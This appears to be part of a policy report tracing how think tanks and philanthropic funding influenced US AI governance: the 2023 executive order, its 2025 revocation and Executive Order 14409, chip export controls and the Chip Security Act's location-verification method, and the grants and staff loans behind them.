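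The order's gene synthesis provisions were legally weaker than the rules proposed in Alstott's testimony, but more detailed. Alstott's rules would have applied to every supplier, while a company that sold nothing to federally funded researchers could ignore the order's framework. The order did not name cloud laboratories or benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own genetic material, though its funding condition mentioned "manufacturers". It went beyond Alstott's requests by directing NIST to help develop technical specifications for screening, and Homeland Security to stress-test the screening systems and report on them every year.

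Companies are more likely to admit to a flaw if regulators and litigants can't use the admission against them. The order probably left out this safe harbour because a president can't simply cancel liability that Congress has created. It did call for a narrower measure in health care, a federal programme to track harmful incidents involving AI.

The gap between the testimony and the order has at least two possible explanations. RAND may have submitted drafts as strong as Alstott's testimony, and White House staff or lawyers cut them back. Or its researchers may have written milder drafts because they knew what a president could do without Congress. Which explanation is correct affects how to judge RAND's influence, because officials rejected much of its advice in the first case and may have accepted nearly all of it in the second.

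### Four versions of a similar programme

RAND was not the only body proposing such measures in 2023. Muehlhauser had published his twelve ideas in April. In the middle of the year the White House asked the public about national priorities for AI, and four GovAI researchers replied. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed five duties for frontier developers. They would have to:

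- assess risks thoroughly, using tests of dangerous capabilities and of how controllable a model is;
- let outside experts examine their models;
- follow shared guidelines on how to deploy a model, given its risks;
- monitor and respond to new information about what models can do;
- meet cybersecurity standards.

They added that deploying frontier models, and perhaps even developing them, might require a licence in future. Customers who wanted more computing power would face further review, a principle they summarised as "more compute, more responsibility".

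| Measure | Muehlhauser, April | GovAI reply, mid-2023 | Alstott, September | The order, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Track and license | Report | No separate reporting duty | Report |
| Large computing clusters | Track chips and license clusters | No separate reporting duty | Report | Report |
| Customers who use a lot of compute | Not listed | Check identity | Check identity | Propose rules for foreign customers |
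| Security of models | Require | Require | Require | Report existing measures |
| Testing | Require, with some by an independent auditor | Require, with outside scrutiny | Require independent assessment | Report the company's own results |
| Power to stop a model | Licences and emergency shutdown | Possibly licences later | Hold back unsafe models | None |
| Sharing safety problems | Incident reports and an antitrust exemption | Not listed | Safe harbour | Health care only |
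| Gene synthesis | Not listed | Not listed | Check customers and screen orders | Screening as a condition of federal funding |

The main duty in section 4.2, to report large training runs, is closer to the GovAI reply than to Alstott's testimony. But Matheny had proposed such a duty to Congress that spring, so RAND could still have been the source. The order's clause about models that evade human control closely matches GovAI's July paper and has no counterpart in Alstott's six recommendations. A critic who looked only at these passages could make a similar case that GovAI wrote the order.

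The order's gene synthesis provisions are stronger evidence of RAND's influence, because neither Muehlhauser nor the GovAI researchers mentioned the subject. But the order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to use existing government guidance where appropriate, so officials had already been working on gene synthesis and did not need RAND to bring it to their attention.

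All three proposals were stronger than the order on security, testing and the power to stop a model. It isn't obvious which of them, if any, the White House started from and weakened.

### Why overlap can't settle who caused what

The four texts may all draw on the same earlier discussions. Muehlhauser wrote that none of his ideas were original to him. Anderljung worked on both GovAI's July paper and its reply to the White House, and Alstott said his testimony built on Matheny's. When several organisations recommend something that officials may already want, it is hard to tell from the final text which organisation was responsible.

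Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little:

Odds after seeing a match = odds before × (chance of a match if RAND supplied the measure ÷ chance of a match if it did not)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that RAND supplied a measure, and that a match is certain if it did. If the measure was popular enough to have an 80% chance of appearing anyway, the match raises the probability that RAND supplied it from 50% to only about 56%. If that chance was 40%, the probability rises to about 71%. An unusual phrase with only a 2% chance of appearing independently would raise it to about 98%. These figures are invented, but they show why shared wording is much better evidence than shared subjects, which Cruz's comparison relies on.

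The sequence of events is also uncertain. If RAND staff were already helping with the executive order by September, Alstott may have been recommending measures that he knew were in a draft. His testimony would then match the order because both came from the same work inside government. Dated drafts and a list of meetings could resolve this, which is why Cruz's unanswered questions were useful.

White House staff may also have shared RAND's views before asking for help. Alstott had worked on technology and security at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy before joining RAND. Matheny, while leading White House policy on technology and security, had recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to help shape the administration's AI policies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The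 Examiner cautioned that such ties do not mean a think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions. Buchanan told the newspaper that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

Officials who already wanted to supervise frontier models might have turned to RAND because they knew and trusted its researchers. RAND would then have helped them carry out the policy more quickly or competently, without persuading them to adopt it. That would still be influence, but if officials would have written something similar anyway, RAND could have written many sentences of section 4 and changed little.

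Public evidence indicates that RAND helped with the order, probably by supplying some of the text of section 4, but how different the order would have been without RAND is unknown.

It is unclear how much existential risk influenced RAND's advice. Its spokesperson told Fox News that existential threat is "not the lens" through which RAND approaches AI. A former Defense Department official, whom Fox did not name, said that fear of a runaway superintelligent system was central to Matheny's concerns. The measures themselves are consistent with either account.

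### The laws behind the order

A president can direct federal agencies but needs authority from Congress to impose most duties on private companies. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It lets the president steer industrial production towards national defence and collect information about the industries involved. The purpose of the reports, according to the Federal Register text, was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

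The power to collect information fits a reporting duty well, but it doesn't obviously let the government license AI models or block their release. This may be the main reason the order required reports rather than the independent assessment Alstott wanted. Even the reporting duty was open to challenge, because companies were mostly building general commercial products, not supplying the armed forces, and a court might have found the connection to defence production too remote. Supporters could reply that the same models might help people attack critical infrastructure, which the order named as one of its concerns. Apparently no court decided the question before the revocation.

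The rules for cloud companies were based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate certain transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. The customer checks therefore covered only foreigners, although an American company or criminal could train the same model on the same computers.

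The proposed rules would have required American cloud companies to report the identity of any foreign customer training a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The companies would also have had to stop foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers made similar reports. Resellers would have had to verify customers' identities and keep details such as their addresses and means of payment. Without these requirements for resellers, a customer could have avoided the checks by renting the same American computers through a foreign intermediary.

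The order's gene synthesis provisions did not need either law, because agencies that fund research can usually attach conditions to the money. The order used conditions on federal funding to influence suppliers that it did not regulate directly.

Legal limits explain many of the differences between the order and the proposals, but probably not all. No obvious legal obstacle prevented the White House from asking for reports on smaller clusters. The White House may have wanted to limit the burden on companies or the amount of information the Commerce Department had to process.

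### What agencies carried out

The White House announced in October 2024 that agencies had completed more than 100 actions on schedule, including every one due in the first year. Developers of the most powerful systems had reported their safety test results, training plans and large computing clusters to the Commerce Department. In September the department had proposed a rule to collect this information every quarter.

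The Department of Energy had developed tools for evaluating AI and used them to test whether models posed a risk to nuclear security. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had finished its framework for screening synthetic genetic material, and agencies planned to require, from 2025, that recipients of research money use suppliers that followed the framework.

The government also moved closer to independent assessment than the order required. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, began testing major models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company had to let the institute hold back a model.

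The White House was reporting on its own performance, and completing an action often meant publishing guidance or a plan. The announcement is good evidence that agencies did much of what Biden told them to do. It doesn't show that any company changed a dangerous model or that the reports prevented an attack. The reporting system also had little time to prove useful, because the order was revoked less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

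### The revocation of January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled many of Biden's directives. A second order later that week dealt specifically with AI and called for the AI Action Plan. The new administration said Biden's order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership, according to Fortune (2025).

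In an April 2024 paper that Cruz quoted in his letter, RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra warned that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider more permanent legislation. A final regulation would also have been harder to remove than an executive order, because an agency normally has to go through a public process to repeal a regulation. The Commerce Department had proposed its quarterly reporting rule but had not finalized it.

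Testing continued under the Trump administration, which renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some of their models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That same month Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order setting out "a clear road map" for evaluating advanced AI.

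### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which called for the classified hacking benchmark and the voluntary 30-day review. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Both orders direct agencies to evaluate dangerous capabilities and use AI to find flaws in government software. They differ mainly in what triggers government attention and whether companies have to cooperate.

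| | The 2023 order | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mainly those above a compute threshold | Those that reach a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Developer's part | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Choose whether to give the government access for up to 30 days |
| Main dangers in the definition or test | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and evasion of human control | Cyberattack |
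| Legal force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, with an explicit statement that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing |

The new system is in one way closer to Alstott's recommendation, because government experts can examine a participating company's model themselves instead of reading the company's results. But companies can refuse to take part, and the test covers only one of the dangers he described.

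The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, such as giving AI systems human values, towards security against outside threats. It also warns that the voluntary process could miss risks if important developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short. The order provides no new money, and collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

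On 5 June Trump signed a related national security memorandum that directs defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement resembles Matheny's 2023 proposal for federal buyers. It covers only systems that those agencies use, not a model that a company keeps for its own research.

Within two weeks of the administration signing an order that disclaimed licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually affect other AI companies.

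In 2023, Alstott had asked for a power to hold back unsafe models, but he wanted officials to use it after an independent assessment. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, criticised the administration for acting against Anthropic on "vaguely specified national security concerns". It argued that officials might bypass the testing period in their own order. Without a stated standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials are responding to a technical danger or to a political dispute.

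Secrecy has also made the voluntary system hard to judge. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design it. On 9 September, Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right were urging the White House to release the framework, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News*. It is reasonable to keep some of the benchmark secret, since publishing every test could help developers train models to pass it, but that is a weaker reason to conceal what companies have agreed to do.

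*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) described the June directives as a move towards a more cautious, custodial stance. The centre-left think tank Third Way (2026) was less satisfied and complained that presidents since 2023 had repeatedly built up and torn down safeguards "by the stroke of a pen".

Officials who had rejected Biden's order later wanted some of the same measures, including early access to powerful models and better security around them. This suggests that advances in AI can push governments towards such measures whoever advises them. It is only modest evidence that RAND was not needed in 2023, because the Trump administration could also draw on RAND's work. RAND's spokesperson said in 2025 that much of its analysis concerned parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including AI evaluations, secure data centres and cybersecurity.

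## CSET, IAPS and the control of AI chips

The control of AI chips is a second case, with a longer public record than RAND's. CSET published its main studies of the chip industry in 2020 and 2021, and the Commerce Department restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Congress may vote this month on a bill to make companies check where exported chips end up, an idea IAPS worked out in detail in 2024.

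### Why chips attracted people worried about catastrophe

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms in moments, so a government would struggle even to find out who has them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are much easier to govern. A data centre with thousands of chips is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell a chip, and officials can count chips and look up their speed. Chip production also depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.

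The case for tracking chips, like the case for a compute threshold, doesn't depend on Carlsmith's argument. Tracking would also help officials cut off the supply of chips if tests or accidents later showed that very large training runs were dangerous.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how governments might enforce rules on AI training at home and check one another's compliance with a future international agreement. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they were processing. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also monitor chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

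Such a system has to account for nearly every chip. Suppose inspectors lose track of 2% of a million chips, each as fast as Nvidia's H100. The missing 20,000 chips, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and reach the 10^26 threshold in about 145 days.

### From CSET's studies to the October 2022 rule

CSET's researchers treated chips as a question of national power. In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained why a country can't easily make do with ordinary processors. They calculated that a specialised chip 1,000 times as efficient equals about 26 years of past progress in general-purpose chips. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), by Khan, Mann and Dahlia Peterson, examined the industry stage by stage and estimated that the United States contributed 39% of its value, American allies and partners 53%, and China 6%.

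The policy advice came mainly from *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), by Khan and Carrick Flynn. China could not run advanced chip factories without equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If those three countries stopped selling it, China would have to keep importing its best chips. Democracies could then still sell chips for ordinary uses but refuse particular buyers, such as China's armed forces or human rights abusers.

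On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of both advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It also limited the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese factories. For chips, the rule multiplied speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Exporters needed a licence if the result was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests:

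312 × 16 = 4,992, with a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second

Nvidia responded with the A800, which was equally fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. The Commerce Department dropped the data-rate test a year later.

The rule resembled CSET's advice on equipment but was harsher on chips, since it covered the whole country rather than particular buyers. Khan and Flynn had wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to act together, but the United States acted first and won over the other two in 2023. The department's stated reasons were military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance, and did not include loss of control. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that in such technologies the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

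| Link between think tanks and the controls | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CSET recommended equipment controls before October 2022 | Its published studies | Documented |
| Former CSET staff worked on chip policy in the White House | Employment records and press reports | Documented |
| CSET's studies shaped the 2022 rule | Similar content and shared staff | Inferred |
| RAND's analyses informed later controls | A remark by Matheny in October 2023 | Claimed by RAND's president |

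CSET's staff ties to the chip restrictions are strong. According to the Washington Examiner, Semafor called Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny recruited from CSET, "one of the key architects" of the restrictions. Khan later worked at the National Security Council. Matheny's own tie to the rule is weaker because he left the White House in June 2022, four months before it came out. But these ties can't show that officials relied on a particular study.

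Others were also advocating the policy. The first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China before CSET published any of these studies. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands coordinate their restrictions. Matheny was one of its commissioners, so CSET's ideas may have reached officials through the commission too. CSET's most likely contribution was detail about which machines mattered most and which countries could withhold them. That would have made an existing policy easier to carry out, much as RAND may have done for the 2023 order.

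Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a White House action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He probably meant the revised controls issued that month. In the quoted remark, he doesn't say what the analyses changed, and he was speaking to his own staff about their success.

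### How a reply time limits a chip's distance

An export licence controls the first sale, but a buyer in a permitted country can resell the chips or ship them to China. A location check tries to detect this by timing a chip's reply to a message. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies quickly can't be far from the sender.

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
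2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular key produced the reply and that it isn't a recording of an old one.
4. The server measures the total time and works out the greatest distance the message could have travelled.

Greatest distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

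A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China, because the nearest part, Hainan island, is nearly 2,000 km away. A reply from Hainan would take about 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable.

Delays can only make a chip look farther from a server than it is. A smuggler can slow down a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network can make a chip fail the test even when it is where its owner says it is. Using several servers in different places helps, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance that each reply time allows.

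Radio links and certain new kinds of fibre leave some room for cheating because they carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, which stretches the 10-millisecond circle to 1,500 km. A chip in Hainan would still be too far from a server in Singapore to pass the check. Near a border, the servers need to be much closer to the chips. Hanoi is little more than 100 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond.

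Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to CSET an estimate that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal in fibre travels 20 miles and back in roughly a third of a millisecond, so even small delays in a router or the chip itself can affect the result. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

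Theft of the secret key would be more serious, because a smuggler who extracted it could leave a small device near the server to answer for a chip that was in China. The check also does not show what the chip is computing or who is renting it. If a Chinese company uses a data centre in Malaysia over the internet, the chips still pass every test because they are where they should be.

### What IAPS and the Center for a New American Security proposed

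Two reports from 2024 turned these ideas into policy proposals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, who worked with IAPS, and Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS. The report proposed building enforcement mechanisms into the chips. For example, a chip might need a licence that the authorities renewed periodically, and stop working properly if the licence lapsed. The report dealt with export controls but also considered how such chips could help to verify compliance with rules on AI development, including international agreements. It recommended that the government coordinate the technical work and give companies a commercial reason to take part, such as easier access to foreign markets for secure chips.

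IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Aarne, took up a smaller problem. Satellite navigation was a poor solution because signals are weak inside data centres and fairly easy to fake. Brass and Aarne favoured timing a chip's replies to trusted servers. Their main concern was smuggling, so the purpose had narrowed before any legislator wrote a bill. Aarne worked on both reports, so they count as one line of research, not as independent support for the same conclusion.

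Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House, including Bill Foster, followed within days. The bill would first require location verification for exported chips, using methods that already worked, and then have the government study stronger mechanisms. This is close to what the two reports recommended, but the bill left out much of the rest of their proposals, including the commercial incentives and any use of chips to check compliance with rules on training.

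No published drafting history shows that the sponsors used either report, and Foster, who was a particle physicist before he entered Congress, could have judged a timing method for himself. But IAPS and CNAS had described the method publicly a year earlier, so their work is a likely source. The evidence for this is no better than the evidence for CSET's influence in 2022.

The bill became weaker as it moved through Congress. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the first version with the one that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the committee's text at length.

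| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A basic security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| A rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms that prove appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

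Stronger mechanisms might therefore arrive four years after the bill became law, or never. The committee's version also lets the Commerce Department choose the basic mechanism. The options include inspections of the buyer's site, companies' statements about where their chips are, and timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The method IAPS developed has thus become one option among several. A company's statement is far weaker evidence than a signed and timed reply.

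Rehman suspects, without direct evidence, that the chip industry won the extra time. Rehman also objects to describing the inspections as "periodic", because a buyer who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason.

### The bill and export policy in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. By July, senators were planning to add it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in it because he wants the military spending.

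Think tanks had supplied the mechanism years earlier, but the urgency came from a scandal and had little to do with their analyses. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. American officials suspect her of spying, which Beijing denies. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later. In the meantime, House Speaker Mike Johnson had spoken of a "developing consensus" on limiting China's access, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

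Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval the sponsors needed before adding the measures to the defence bill, whose text may appear within days.

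| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months; limits on remote access; 30 days for Congress to block other licences |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to align their own rules |

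The MATCH Act is the closest of the three to CSET's original advice because it covers the Dutch and Japanese equipment that Khan and Flynn thought China could not replace. Negotiators softened it so that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports tougher rules. He told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, and he expected the White House to bargain.

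Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, case by case, instead of presuming refusal as it did under the 2022 rule. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

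An H200 is about as fast as an H100 in raw arithmetic. If companies had bought all the approved chips and linked them together, the cluster could have performed nearly 9 × 10^20 operations per second. At 40% efficiency, it would have completed 10^26 operations in a little over three days. No single buyer was allowed nearly that many chips, and approved chips were not necessarily sold. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

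In mid-November the administration also moved to block Chinese companies' remote access to the newest chips abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said no further restrictions on the older chips were necessary, though the sponsors of the three bills evidently disagree.

### What changed when the purpose changed

Shavit wanted to check compliance with rules that might apply to everyone, while the Chip Security Act would help one country keep chips from another. According to a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, the export limits are meant to prevent the Chinese military from benefiting. The two aims need some of the same technology but require several different design choices.

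| | To verify limits on dangerous training | The Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | All large stocks, including those in the United States | Chips exported to or moved within foreign countries |
| What officials learn | Where chips are and what they are training | Whether chips have gone to a forbidden place |
| Who must trust the results | Every government in the agreement | The US Commerce Department |
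| Permanent record of locations and users | Essential | Optional |

The first row matters most for loss of control. The act does not cover a chip in Texas or a licensed chip in an approved country, even if that chip trains the world's most capable model.

Critics can also argue that the change damages the original aim. An international agreement would work only if China accepted location checks, and it may be less willing to do so after American officials have used them against it. Restrictions also give China a reason to make its own chips, whose location American servers couldn't check. If it succeeds, foreign governments will know less about Chinese computing than they do today. Chow reported that the Chinese embassy responded to the three bills by demanding that the United States stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The complaint is predictable diplomacy,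 but a safety agreement would need China's cooperation more than any other government's.

It is less clear whether the controls make an AI race more dangerous. If closely matched rivals are the most dangerous, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues, controls that widened the American lead could lower the risk, but only if American companies used the lead to be more careful, which none of the three bills requires. China might also respond to a widening gap by taking more risks.

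Supporters reply that the controls keep later safety measures possible. A country that has lost track of several million chips can't easily find them again, but one that already tracks exports could extend the system to domestic data centres. The act would also create demand for secure chips and trusted servers, which could help the very small field of verification grow. Rehman, who wants an international pause in AI development, supports the bill partly on these grounds and asks Congress to make the register of chip locations compulsory because it could help verify a treaty.

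This reply is persuasive about equipment and records, which could serve either purpose, but it doesn't address trust. Inspectors from two rival countries would need servers that neither side controlled and chip keys that both sides believed were safe. The Commerce Department has no reason to pay for either if its only task is to catch smugglers. Changes such as compulsory records, surprise inspections and a pilot scheme for American data centres would preserve more of the original purpose without weakening enforcement against China.

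### The chip industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

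Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses communication delays and data sent by the servers to check whether chips are in authorised places (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has given no starting date for the requirement, and software that works with cooperative customers may not stop a determined smuggler. But it is now hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible.

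The security objection deserves more weight. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued that a hidden way to disable a chip would help hackers. This is a reasonable concern about the lapsing licences in the CNAS report, since an attacker who took over the licensing system might shut down thousands of chips at once. It is a much weaker objection to a signed reply that reveals only a rough location and gives nobody control over the chip.

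Companies also fear losing customers who don't want American officials to know where their computers are. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that the chip had such features. Buyers elsewhere could have the same worry, but they have few alternatives as long as Nvidia's chips remain the best available.

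In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to keep another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, reminded Huang of this at the hearing on 3 December and accused him of now claiming to support the measure, according to Faisal. Huang said he did not recall the remark Banks was referring to, but acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

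## Funders and staff exchanges

Think tanks need clients or donors to fund the work of turning risk analyses into policy proposals. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has often funded this work on catastrophic AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, publishes a record of many of the grants.

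### The grants

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the 2023 order, again to spend at Matheny's discretion. For this gift, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* also lists RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies as uses.

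Good Ventures records two later gifts of $2.5 million each, under the headings *Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) and *Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2025). Open Philanthropy gave another $6 million, which Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Alstott was running that centre when he testified to the Senate in September 2023. The five gifts total $27 million.

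The $16 million from 2023 was about 3% of RAND's annual revenue, but Matheny could spend it on dangers that no agency had asked about. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports that federal agencies supplied 71% of its $469.7 million revenue in the 2025 financial year.

CSET relied much more heavily on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a five-year grant of $55 million, made in January 2019 to launch the centre, and lists two more from 2021, of $8 million and $38.92 million, for a total of $101.9 million. The Washington Examiner reports $97 million for the same period and says Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's funding. The difference probably comes from the 2021 grants. Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, reported the last one as $42 million, which adds up to $97 million with the original $55 million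 if the $8 million grant is left out.

CSET has since found other donors. Open Philanthropy is still the only donor listed above $10 million, the top category in CSET's *Funding Policy*, but the list also includes Google.org, the Musk Foundation, Microsoft, Apple, Scale AI and Nvidia, which gave less than $15,000.

GovAI and IAPS both refuse company money. Open Philanthropy gave IAPS $2.9 million in January 2024 and another $828,049 that April. A grant of $11.5 million over two years followed in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. IAPS says only that its money comes from nonprofit foundations and individuals, and that it turns down funding that might compromise its independence. GovAI gave more detail before it had its own charitable registration, stating that most of its funding had come from Open Philanthropy, with smaller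 amounts from four other institutions, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records a further $2.8 million. Refusing company money avoids one conflict of interest, but it leaves both organisations more dependent on a few foundations.

Open Philanthropy was involved at several stages of turning risk analyses into policy proposals. Carlsmith was on its staff when he wrote his risk analysis. Muehlhauser, who wrote the twelve policy ideas, investigated the CSET grant and recommended both 2023 gifts to RAND. Open Philanthropy also paid many of the people at CSET, GovAI and IAPS who worked out detailed proposals. An official who hears similar advice from all these people and organizations should not count it as several independent opinions.

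### Borrowing staff from a university

Money also affects policy through the people it trains and employs. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, other governments and some nonprofits. The rules, in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, work as follows:

1. The lending organisation must qualify. A university needs no special approval. A nonprofit has to satisfy the agency that one of its main functions is research, advice or similar services for governments or universities. Federally funded research centres, such as the four that RAND runs, qualify if they are on an official list.
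2. The employee must have spent at least 90 days in a career position there.
3. The employee, the organisation and the agency sign an agreement that records their obligations.
4. The assignment lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years the employee has to go back for at least 12 months before another assignment.
5. The agency or the organisation can end the assignment at any time. It ends automatically if the employee leaves the original employer.

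According to the archived guidance *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, staff on loan to a federal agency can supervise federal employees and are subject to federal conflict-of-interest laws. Under the same guidance, agencies should not offer these staff permanent jobs.

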